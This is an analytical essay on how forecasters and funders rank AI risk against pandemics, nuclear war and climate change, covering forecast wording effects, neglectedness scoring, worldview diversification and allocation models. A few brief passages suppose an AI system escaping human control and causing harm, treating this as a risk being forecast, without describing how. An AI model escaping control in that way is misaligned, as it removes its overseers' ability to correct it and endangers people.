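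The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a track record on questions closer to AI catastrophe. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast AI disasters of many sizes, including ones that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in including smaller disasters, because people can observe them and might learn something about larger ones. Astronomers use small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but they can use physics to work out how the two numbers are related. Nobody knows of a similar rule for AI. A thousand deaths from faulty medical software might reveal little about the chance of losing control of a more capable system.

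The best AI models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but good scores on those questions can't show whether a model or a person exaggerates tiny risks.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, defends publishing the numbers in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says officials already act on forecasts but rarely state them. Holding a congressional hearing on AI risk, for example, implies that the risk is big enough to matter. Published estimates let people say whether they are more or less worried than the forecasters, and why. Karger compares the estimates to surveys of expected inflation, which economists have run since the 1960s.

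Harford doubts that trading estimates of "P(doom)", the probability of doom, is a good way to start a policy discussion. People often make predictions for small talk, for attention or to build a reputation, and even an accurate forecast can miss what matters. He gives the example of a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. A single probability of AI extinction has the same weakness, because it doesn't help a funder choose between biosecurity, better control of AI systems and diplomacy.

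### Percentages and odds

The institute's survey of the public gives the best evidence that the estimates depend on how researchers ask for them. The institute asked 912 college graduates the tournament's extinction questions. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians were between those of the superforecasters and the specialists.

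The institute then questioned people from the same sample again. This time it showed them ten events with known probabilities, including tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

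The institute made both changes at once, so it's unclear whether the odds format or the examples mattered more. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that in a later version without the least likely examples, several people chose the lowest remaining number. They may have meant only that the risk was very small, and someone who thinks in percentages may mean the same by "2%." Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and put the chance of extinction from AI at about 15%.

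When the interview came out in September 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute hadn't tried the odds method on superforecasters or specialists. One of its employees, commenting on the institute's announcement of the tournament results, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most specialists already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking about probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be huge. For example, if the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction from AI fell a thousandfold, it would become about 1 in 260,000. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a 2025 review from the institute, still lists better methods for low-probability forecasts as future work.

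Researchers can test such methods on questions with known answers. In one experiment, led by Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov, people estimate the chances of rare events. A typical question might be how likely an American is to die of a bee or wasp sting. Early results from a few hundred people suggest that some ways of asking give more accurate estimates than others.

Very low answers are vulnerable to mistaken reasoning because, as *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out, a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The same problem weakened the estimate of 1 in 1,000,000 for extinction from climate change. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone's reasons for dismissing AI risk are mistaken, and the true risk would then be 1%, that possibility alone adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, which is 300 times the public's answer when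 asked for odds. The survey therefore gives good reason to distrust the 2%, but not to believe the 1 in 30 million.

### Where one cause ends and another begins

The philosopher Michael Plant gives an example of how someone ranking causes could make one look neglected. Suppose donors already spend a lot on poverty and a dollar does equal good for any poor person. Plant picks one person who receives no aid and calls helping that person a cause. Nobody has spent anything on it, so it looks infinitely neglected and ranks above every other cause. But by assumption, a dollar does no more good for that person than for any other poor person.

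The importance, tractability and neglectedness formula avoids this mistake if the ranker fills in all three ratios. Suppose a million people are poor, ending one person's poverty costs $1,000, and donors have spent $500 million. One of the poor people has received only $10. The table shows what another $1,000 would do.

| Cause | Importance: people helped per 1% solved | Tractability: share solved per 1% more money | Neglectedness: increase from $1,000 | Product: people helped |
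|---|---|---|---|---|
| All poverty | 10,000 | 0.5% | 0.0002% | 1 |
| One poor person | 0.01 | 0.01% | 10,000% | 1 |

The one-person cause looks 50 million times as neglected, but its lower importance and tractability cancel this out exactly. The example misleads only someone who ignores tractability or assumes it is the same for both causes.

People who compare AI with climate change often do assume that, so the boundaries matter in their comparisons. If someone divides climate change into ten parts, each with a tenth of the risk and a tenth of the money, every part ranks where the whole did. But if one part has 20% of the risk and gets 1% of the money, it scores 20 times as high as climate change as a whole. That nearly closes AI's lead, which is 25–39 times based on the superforecasters' figures and the latest funding. AI risk has neglected parts too, and 80,000 Hours gave that as a reason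 to add AI-enabled power grabs to its list.

80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and health in Kenya looks more pressing than health in Costa Rica. 80,000 Hours accepts these findings because the narrow problem really is the better choice. But a comparison misleads when one side is narrow and the other broad, and 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. It recommends defining each problem clearly before scoring it.

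Rankers must also choose whether to count money or people. By my arithmetic on 80,000 Hours' scale, AI safety would score about 5.6 for neglectedness based on its roughly 1,500 staff, but only 3.5 based on the $1.8 billion expected in 2026. That gap represents a factor of about 12 in neglectedness. 80,000 Hours tells users to take the lower score because it reflects where most of the resources are.

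### Trading extinction against income and health

To compare a threat to civilization with a disease, a ranker has to decide how many years of healthy life are worth as much as a cut in the risk of extinction. On the 80,000 Hours scale, each of these benefits earns 10 points:

- cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01%
- raising world output by $1 trillion a year
- raising the incomes of the poorest 2 billion people by $30 billion
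- saving 10 million years of healthy life each year

80,000 Hours says that these rates are its own judgment calls and that its reasoning is hard to make explicit. It also says its choice of measures isn't fully up to date.

Other reasonable people could choose very different rates. If only people alive today count, and they have 40 years left on average, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves 820,000 lives in expectation, or about 33 million years of life. A health program that saves 10 million years of life annually would match that in a little over three years. If Bostrom's 10^16 future lives count too, at 70 years each, the program would have to run for 7 million years to match the same cut in risk.

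A different rate would not easily put climate change above AI on importance. On the 80,000 Hours scale, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI counts as much as losing 380 million years of healthy life annually. Bressler's results imply 10–25 million heat deaths by 2100 under current policies. If each death means 10 lost years of healthy life, that is about 1.3–3.3 million years lost annually, which makes AI 115–285 times as important. Counting only people alive today would reduce that to about 5–13 times. Climate change would then match AI only if famine, floods and disease raised its toll to at least five times the heat deaths.

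80,000 Hours tells users to score a problem only on the measure where it has the largest effect, so someone who scores climate change by its extinction risk would ignore its heat deaths. If climate change adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk of extinction, as 80,000 Hours guesses, including the heat deaths would raise its score only slightly, by at most a quarter of a point.

Rankers can also avoid exchange rates by publishing several lists. One reader, commenting under Arden's reply on how 80,000 Hours makes its rankings, suggests separate rankings for improving welfare in the next few decades, reducing global catastrophes and reducing extinction risk. The reader guesses that farmed animals would top the first list, biological risks the second and AI the third. Donors could then choose the list that matches their values, but a donor who cares about all three goals would still have to weigh them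 against one another.

Exchange rates between measures matter much less for comparing AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war with one another, because a ranker can score all three by their risk of extinction. 80,000 Hours says its method is most robust when problems share a measure.

### Who decides?

80,000 Hours once published numerical scores in its list of problems but later dropped them. Arden, then its website director, explained that the rough calculations behind the scores weren't really the basis for the staff's views, and that the scores implied more precision than anyone had. The framework still strongly influenced the ranking, but staff used it as a way of thinking about problems instead of adding up scores.

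Without scores, the order depends more on who sets it. Arden described asking staff and outside advisers for their personal rankings and discussing them at length internally. Arden, the "point person" at the time, then combined the answers without a vote or formula, using the previous list as a starting point. Arden acknowledged that this gave the point person's views an outsized influence. 80,000 Hours had two research staff then, and it didn't publish the surveys.

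A reader noted that all six advisers named on the website had close ties to effective altruism and longtermism. Arden replied that 80,000 Hours also consulted many people it didn't list. It found credible specialists harder to recruit outside its network, partly because people who share its values are more willing to give it their time. That is understandable, but recruiting this way still produces a panel whose members already tend to agree.

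Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a broader version of this complaint in "Democratising Risk" (2021). They argued that the study of existential risk affects all of humanity and shouldn't depend on the beliefs of a small, unrepresentative and powerful group. Similar objections are older than the field. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000) examines the safety of physics experiments that some people feared could cause such a catastrophe. It objects that the people running the experiments chose which scientists to consult, and that those scientists' personal standards decided how much risk was acceptable for everyone.

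One reply is that nobody has to follow a private organization's advice. A student can ignore 80,000 Hours, and a donor can give to another cause. This reply is weaker when funders use a private ranking to choose which laws to campaign for, because everyone has to obey the laws that pass.

Asking more people could change the values behind the ranking more than the estimates of risk. In the institute's surveys, the public gave AI a higher chance of causing extinction than the superforecasters did when answering in percentages, so the worry isn't confined to effective altruists, though the public's answers in odds make that evidence much weaker. In the 22-country survey, 36% of people put climate change and the environment among the world's top three problems, so a public vote might well rank climate change above AI. The public has a strong claim to decide how much future generations should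 count, but it has no special knowledge of how likely an AI system is to escape human control.

A reader suggested a new scoring formula built from the factors that really drive the staff's views. Arden doubted it was a priority and expected it would still imply too much precision. The reader also suggested combining the advisers' rankings by a formula, as forecasting groups do. Comparing the combined ranking with the published one would at least show how much the published one depended on one person's judgment.

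### Which parts of the order survive?

The tournament's median forecasts can show which parts of the ranking don't depend on the choice of forecasters. Each number in the table is a group's estimate for AI divided by its estimate for another threat, so a number above 1 means the group thought AI was more likely to cause the disaster. The specialists are people who work on each threat.

| AI compared with | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, specialists | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, specialists |
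|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5.1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Engineered pathogens | 38 | 3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| Natural pathogens | 211 | 300 | 2.1 | 14 |

In every column, AI ranks above both kinds of pathogen, and nuclear weapons rank above natural pathogens. The other comparisons depend on the group or the size of the disaster. For example, only the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI, and only for catastrophe.

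The two groups sometimes agreed more closely on the ratio between two risks than on the risks themselves, but not always. Both put the risk of extinction from AI at about five times the risk from nuclear weapons, but one put it at 38 times the risk from engineered pathogens and the other at 3 times. For catastrophe, the groups nearly agreed about natural pathogens and differed more than fivefold about AI, so they disagreed more about the ratio between the two risks than about natural pathogens alone.

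Newer forecasts allow another check. The Forecasting Research Institute recently asked a panel of experts and the four AI models for the chance that AI will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and for the chance that any cause will. I divided the median forecast for AI by the median for any cause to estimate AI's share of the total risk.

| Forecasters | AI causes a catastrophe | Any catastrophe | AI's share |
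|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 9% | 24% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | 12% | 20% | 60% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Four AI models, 2026 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The estimates of AI risk differ almost sixfold, but the estimates of AI's share of the total danger differ less than threefold. All but the superforecasters attribute at least half of the danger to AI. The models aren't fully independent evidence, since they have presumably learned from earlier forecasts. They also disagree with each other, with estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%.

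The public's answers fit the same pattern. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages and half when they answered in odds, even though both medians were more than half a million times lower in odds. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who choose the lowest number on a list will give similar answers for every risk.

Steady ratios are enough to rank AI against nuclear war and pandemics, but not against threats that are almost certain to kill many people. If the probability of extinction from AI is 2%, the expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive today would be 164 million, far more than the 10–25 million heat deaths that Bressler's results imply. If it is 1 in 30 million, the expected deaths would be about 270. For someone who counts only people alive today, whether AI ranks above climate change therefore depends on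 the probability of extinction from AI, the estimate that changes most with the wording of the question.

Disagreement about AI may also be largely about timing. In a later study by the institute, 22 people who were either very worried or very skeptical about AI risk spent 50 to 100 hours examining each other's arguments. The worried group initially put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the skeptics at 0.1%, and the two sides barely converged, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. Even the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that little evidence can settle the matter soon.

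But the two groups came much closer when asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next 1,000 years, including cases where AI kills at least half of humanity and leaves the survivors much worse off. The worried group gave a 40% chance and the skeptics gave 30%. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. A funder who trusts the skeptics thus has less reason to hurry, but little reason to dismiss the danger.

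### Can a funder decline to rank?

Some people respond to these problems by refusing to rank at all. Willis and colleagues assessed each hazard for the US government without combining the results into a single ranking. This lets readers see the evidence for each hazard, but Congress still has to set a budget that will favor some hazards over others.

Splitting the money equally is also a judgment. If a foundation gave $25 million each to AI safety, climate work and pandemic prevention, it would raise AI safety funding by about 1.4%, climate philanthropy by about 0.2% and philanthropic spending on pandemic prevention by about 2.5%, based on the latest figures. Equal grants are the best choice only if a dollar does the same good in all three fields, which is a strong claim about such different problems.

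Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must prioritize, and note that no government worries much about alien invasion. They want governments to choose policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Karger similarly suggests that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might still agree on measures such as making AI companies legally liable for harm, although the institute hadn't tested this when he said so.

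This approach makes the exact probabilities less important, but it can also rule out measures that are worth their cost only if the risk is high. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to work well if the risk is high. The approach also doesn't rank the policies that it supports. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases and testing AI systems for dangerous abilities might both be useful even if the worst disasters never come, but a government with money for only one would still have to choose.

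## How do funders divide money when the ranking stays uncertain?

Foundations have to spend their budgets whether or not they trust any ranking of causes. They use several rules to divide the money, and different rules can lead to very different allocations of the same budget.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to divide among AI safety, pandemic prevention and climate work. Its staff have guessed how many deaths each additional $20 million would prevent in expectation in each area, given what other donors already spend.

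| Invented foundation's money | AI | Pandemics | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $20 million | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Second $20 million | 6,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Third $20 million | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,600 |
| Fourth $20 million | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2,300 |
| Fifth $20 million | 1,500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Returns diminish in all three columns, but most slowly for climate work, where another $100 million changes little.

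### Everything on the top cause

A $10,000 gift is too small to lower the rates in any of these columns. At the first-row rates, it would avert an expected 5 deaths if it all went to AI, 2.5 if it went to pandemics, 1.75 if it went to climate, and about 3 if split equally among them. A donor who wants to avert as many expected deaths as possible should give everything to AI, even without much confidence in the ranking. The estimates already account for the chance that the work achieves nothing. Splitting the gift makes it less likely that all of it is wasted, but lowers the expected number of deaths averted.

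Giving everything to one cause seems strange to people because they are used to spreading their savings. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, gives the standard reply in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). An investor who loses everything is ruined, but a donor whose gift fails suffers no special harm, so donors can take risks that investors should avoid.

The advice changes if thousands of small donors follow the same ranking. Their combined gifts would face the diminishing returns shown in the AI column, so an organization that advises them should divide the total as a large foundation would. If the invented foundation put all $100 million into AI, it would avert 24,000 expected deaths, but the last $20 million would avert only 1,500 of them. That $20 million would avert 5,000 if it went to pandemics instead.

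### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky's alternative was worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and methods that favors a certain kind of giving.

The invented foundation's staff might take three worldviews seriously. In the first, future generations count in full, which favors work on AI risk. In the second, only people alive today count, which favors work on pandemics. The third is based on what rich countries owe to people harmed by their emissions, and it favors climate work. If the staff find these worldviews 40%, 35% and 25% credible, the simplest version of the rule would give AI $40 million, pandemics $35 million and climate $25 million.

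One of Karnofsky's reasons for dividing money is that returns diminish. He guessed that in a field like AI risk, beyond a certain point, ten times as much money would achieve only about twice as much. A footnote in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Worldview Diversification* gives an example with ten worldviews, one of them five times as good to fund as each of the others. Funding all ten equally does 14 units of good, 5 from the best and 1 from each of the others, while giving all the money to the best does only 10.

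Equal shares aren't the best division even in that case, and Karnofsky doesn't recommend them. If his guess about returns held at every scale, the best division would give the top worldview just over half the money and do about 15.7 units of good. The argument for equal shares also weakens as the gap between worldviews grows. With ten worldviews, giving everything to the best one beats equal shares once it is more than nine times as good as the others. AI's lead over climate work is 25–39 times on the superforecasters' figures and the latest funding, so a funder who accepts those figures can't justify equal shares this way. Karnofsky agrees that diminishing returns don't outweigh a gap of several factors of ten, but he thought the plausible worldviews were roughly comparable once he allowed for doubts about the calculations.

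His other main reason is fairness. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the others should put some of it into everyone's causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. The rich person's own cause would lose about half of what it could have achieved, and the others would gain far more than they could have paid for.

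Spreading money across fields also has practical benefits. A funder with staff in several fields can change direction quickly if its views change, and can advise donors who don't share its best guess about which cause matters most. It can also learn from its results. A foundation that funds only long shots might never have a success, even if its judgment is good, and nobody could tell whether it was unlucky or wrong.

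### How Open Philanthropy set its budgets

Open Philanthropy said in a January 2018 update that it planned to divide its money into "buckets", each with its own standard for judging grants. The size of a bucket would depend partly on how credible staff found the worldview behind it. A worldview could also get more money if the stakes would be much higher were it true.

Staff would also consider what deals people with different worldviews might have made before seeing the evidence. At the invented foundation, the person who favors AI and the person who favors climate work might have agreed that AI would get an extra $10 million if the chance of civilization collapsing this century turned out to be above 10%, and that climate would get it if the chance was below 1%. The foundation would then check the risk estimates and honor the deal.

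Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half its money to work on the long-term future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", meaning GiveWell's recommendations. It arrived at the 10% by judgment rather than calculation, and felt that less than 1% was clearly too small and more than 50% clearly too large. The funders of Good Ventures would make the final decision.

Coefficient Giving still uses the approach. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and the welfare of animals as well as people. The funder divides money among them based on how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula, and accepts that the result won't be the best by any single standard. Like Karnofsky, it thinks small donors can reasonably focus on one area.

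Dividing money among worldviews doesn't settle how much should go to AI and how much to pandemics, because both belong to the catastrophic risk worldview. Climate change has no worldview of its own and would have to compete for money within one of the four.

### Why not use a single scale?

Coefficient Giving thinks some worldviews have no common unit of value. Open Philanthropy's 2018 update illustrates this with two views about animals. A human-centered view gives chickens no weight, while an animal-inclusive view counts improving a chicken's life as at least 1% as valuable as improving a person's. Suppose a funder gives the animal-inclusive view a 10% chance of being right. If the funder measures value in human lives, a chicken counts for at least 0.1% of a person, and most of the money goes to chickens because campaigns can help so many of them so cheaply. If the funder measures value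 in chicken lives, the human-centered view makes one person worth an enormous number of chickens, and the money goes to people. The two views give no basis for choosing between these units. Open Philanthropy thought a similar problem arose between people alive today and future generations, the comparison that matters most for AI and climate change.

Sempere (2023) argues in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that fixed budgets waste money even if there is no common unit for comparing causes. Suppose that this year another $1 million for AI would train 10 safety researchers, while the last $1 million for climate protects 3,000 farms from drought. Next year, the last $1 million for AI trains only 5 researchers, while another $1 million for climate would protect 6,000 farms. A foundation that moved $1 million from climate to AI this year and the same amount back next year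 would train 5 more researchers and protect 3,000 more farms than if it kept both budgets fixed. Its staff could see that this is better without agreeing on how many farms a researcher is worth.

Funders could let the staff responsible for each worldview trade money with one another, but Sempere dislikes this because the result would depend on who bargained hardest. He would rather funders estimate how much they value progress in each area and spend accordingly. He thinks the research would cost less than $10 million, though he admits that estimates for speculative work on the long-term future are still very rudimentary.

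Open Philanthropy had practical reasons for keeping budgets stable. Specialists can plan better, and nobody has to compare every AI grant with every climate grant when different people know the details of each. Programs could capture much of the gain in Sempere's example if they could save money for a better year or borrow against the next one. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* quotes a blunter answer to such objections from Alexander Berger of Coefficient, who trusts philosophy a little less than some of his critics do, so a lack of philosophical rigor doesn't seem devastating to him.

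### Equalizing the last dollar

A funder who accepts a common unit can move money between causes until the last dollar does equal good in each. The invented foundation would choose the five largest numbers in its table, putting $60 million into AI, $20 million into pandemics and $20 million into climate. This would avert an expected 28,500 deaths, compared with about 27,500 if it divided the money by credibility. Foundations' budgets are small enough for this step-by-step method, unlike those of the governments in Martin and Pindyck's model.

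Coefficient Giving applies the rule mainly in global health and wellbeing, where it can convert health and income into one unit. According to its *Cost-Effectiveness*, a grant must normally buy at least about a year of healthy life for every $50. A 10% chance of a very large success counts as much as a certain success a tenth the size. If one program can't find enough grants that meet the standard and another has too many, Coefficient can advise donors to move money from the first to the second.

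The rule recommends splitting the money only if returns fall quickly enough. If returns are logarithmic across the whole field, AI safety funding would have to grow from $1.8 billion to roughly $45–70 billion a year before AI's 25- to 39-fold lead over climate change disappeared, so an extra $100 million would barely change the comparison. The steep fall in the invented table would need another cause, such as a shortage of good projects or people to run them.

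Funders can also misjudge where returns start to fall. In 2016 Karnofsky thought tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field like AI risk over the next decade or so. Coefficient now expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI in 2026. The field has since grown and attracted more talented people, so his guess may have been right at the time, but a foundation that treated it as a permanent limit would have stopped increasing its funding much too soon.

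The value of an additional dollar also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving says a group working on European AI policy benefits from having identifiably European donors, and a conservative group from having conservative ones. A small donor who fits one of these descriptions could do more good than a large foundation giving the same amount.

### What changes when a funder dislikes long shots?

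Rethink Priorities has tried to put all these judgments into one model, which compares charitable funds across causes. Users choose how much to value future people and animals, how to treat unlikely successes, and how to combine worldviews that disagree. In May 2026 the group launched a fund that follows the model's results. *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round* reports that the fund has paid out more than $700,000.

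Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows how much the choices matter. In its examples, the "long-term" view counts future people and maximizes expected value. The "skeptical" view has the same values but treats the most optimistic outcomes with more doubt. Neither view gives weight to animals.

| View | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term | $10 million | All to a biosecurity fund |
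| Long-term | $100 million | $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear risk |
| Skeptical | $10 million | All to GiveWell |
| 80% skeptical, 20% long-term, each with its own share | $10 million | $8 million to GiveWell, $2 million to biosecurity |
| 80% skeptical, 20% long-term, scores averaged | $10 million | All to biosecurity |

The AI fund gets nothing in any of these examples. Under the long-term view its score is about a tenth of the biosecurity fund's, although Ord and the tournament's forecasters all thought AI was the larger danger. Both can be right, because the model scores what another dollar would do, not how large the threat is. The model also depends on guesses that Rethink Priorities calls genuinely uncertain. Its *Methodology* warns that small changes in how total extinction risk is split among AI, biology and nuclear weapons can move a large part of the money.

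The skeptical view gives less weight to the best outcomes. Every simulated outcome up to the 97.5th percentile counts in full. Above that, the weight at percentile p is e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5)), falling to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th. The weights are then scaled to average 1.

This rule would completely change the invented foundation's choice. Suppose its AI grants have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a huge success, its pandemic grants have a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller one, and its climate grants are almost certain to work. The AI successes all fall in the top 0.1% of outcomes, so the AI grants have no value under the rule. The pandemic grants keep about 80% of their value and the climate grants keep all of it. Three of the five best $20 million grants are now in climate and two are in pandemics, so climate gets $60 million, pandemics $40 million and AI nothing.

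The rule may be too harsh on work to reduce catastrophic risks. It cuts the best outcomes but counts the worst ones in full, so work that could either help or backfire can easily get a negative score. All three catastrophic risk funds score below zero, and the AI fund scores by far the lowest.

The skeptical view is averse to the risk of wasting a donation. Risk aversion can also mean wanting to avoid the worst possible state of the world, which is a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes, even if each grant will probably achieve nothing. Comments under *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* (2026) distinguish these two attitudes, and Rethink Priorities has a method for modeling the second. A funder's caution alone therefore doesn't determine whether it should favor AI or climate work.

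### A parliament of moral views

Rethink Priorities also built a Moral Parliament Tool for funders who are unsure of their values. The user fills an imaginary parliament with delegates for different moral views, in proportion to how plausible each view seems, then chooses a rule for how the delegates decide.

The invented foundation's parliament would have 40 delegates for future generations, 35 for people alive today and 25 for climate justice. The table shows how each group rates each cause as a use of money, from 0 to 10.

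| Delegates | AI | Pandemics | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for future generations | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 35 for people alive today | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| 25 for climate justice | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Weighted average | 4.95 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

If each group spends its own share, AI again gets $40 million, pandemics $35 million and climate $25 million. If the foundation funds only the cause with the highest average, pandemics get all $100 million, because they are the best compromise.

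This result assumes that a score of 10 means the same to every group. The delegates for future generations might say a hundred times as much is at stake under their view. If the foundation multiplies their scores by 100, AI's average rises to about 401 and pandemics' to about 125, so AI gets everything. AI would still win if those delegates held only one seat in a hundred and the others split the rest in roughly the same proportions. A funder can reach almost any result by choosing how to compare the groups' scores.

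Rethink Priorities doesn't think anyone has found the right rule for combining views, so it runs six rules and averages the results, weighted by its confidence in each. That keeps any one rule from deciding the outcome, but choosing the weights also takes judgment. One commenter worried that the research team leaned toward animal welfare and catastrophic risk. A member of Rethink Priorities replied that no organization in effective altruism is unbiased, which is why Rethink Priorities publishes its assumptions for others to challenge.

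The model doesn't yet cover climate change, so a donor can't use it to choose between AI and climate work. Rethink Priorities is assessing climate funds and may add some.

### Foundations that choose a cause first

Most climate foundations never face these problems, because their founders chose the cause and staff compare only climate projects. Even effective altruists rarely compare projects directly across causes. Rethink Priorities estimates that such comparisons got only 2% of the movement's prioritization effort in 2025, and the rest went to choosing broad causes or comparing projects within them.

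If the hypothetical foundation could fund only climate work, it would avert 13,400 expected deaths, fewer than half as many as under the best division of its money. It would also have no staff watching for changes, so it wouldn't notice if climate work became crowded or another threat grew.

Specialization has advantages that the table leaves out. Staff who spend their careers on climate change know which campaigners get results and which laws are nearing a vote. If that knowledge let them find projects twice as good as a general funder could, the foundation would avert 26,800 expected deaths, almost as many as the best division. Grantees can also plan years ahead if they know the foundation won't leave when a new ranking comes out.

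Many donors would not give the money to AI safety anyway. Someone who founded a climate charity after losing a home to a flood might give less, or nothing, to a cause chosen using cost-effectiveness estimates. For that donor, the fair comparison is between a good climate project and a mediocre one. A donor without such an attachment gives up more by committing to one cause in advance.

### Work that reduces several risks

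Funders can also hedge by paying for work that helps with several threats. Food reserves and crops that grow in poor conditions could save lives after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or several failed harvests in a row, and early warning of a disease outbreak is useful whatever its cause. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy made a similar case for promoting peace between major military powers, which could reduce risks that nobody has identified yet, and for improving how governments make high-stakes decisions.

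Ranking by cause can hide the value of work that reduces several risks at once. Suppose the invented foundation could spend $20 million on an early-warning system that would avert 1,500 expected deaths from AI-enabled attacks, 2,000 from other pandemics and 1,000 from outbreaks that a warmer climate makes more likely. The pandemic specialist would reject it, because the first $20 million of ordinary pandemic work averts 5,000 deaths and the next $20 million averts 3,000. The AI and climate specialists would reject it too. But the system would avert 4,500 deaths in total, compared with 3,500 from the climate grants in the best division, so replacing those grants with it would raise the foundation's total from 28,500 to 29,500.

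The system would also be a safer choice in case the foundation is wrong about AI. If AI did not help attackers at all, the system would still avert 3,000 expected deaths, while grants aimed only at AI-enabled attacks would avert none.

A project that helps against several threats isn't necessarily a good one. An early-warning system for disease does nothing about an AI system that escapes human control and causes harm by means other than disease. If the early-warning system averted only 500 deaths from each of three threats, the total of 1,500 would be too low to justify funding it.
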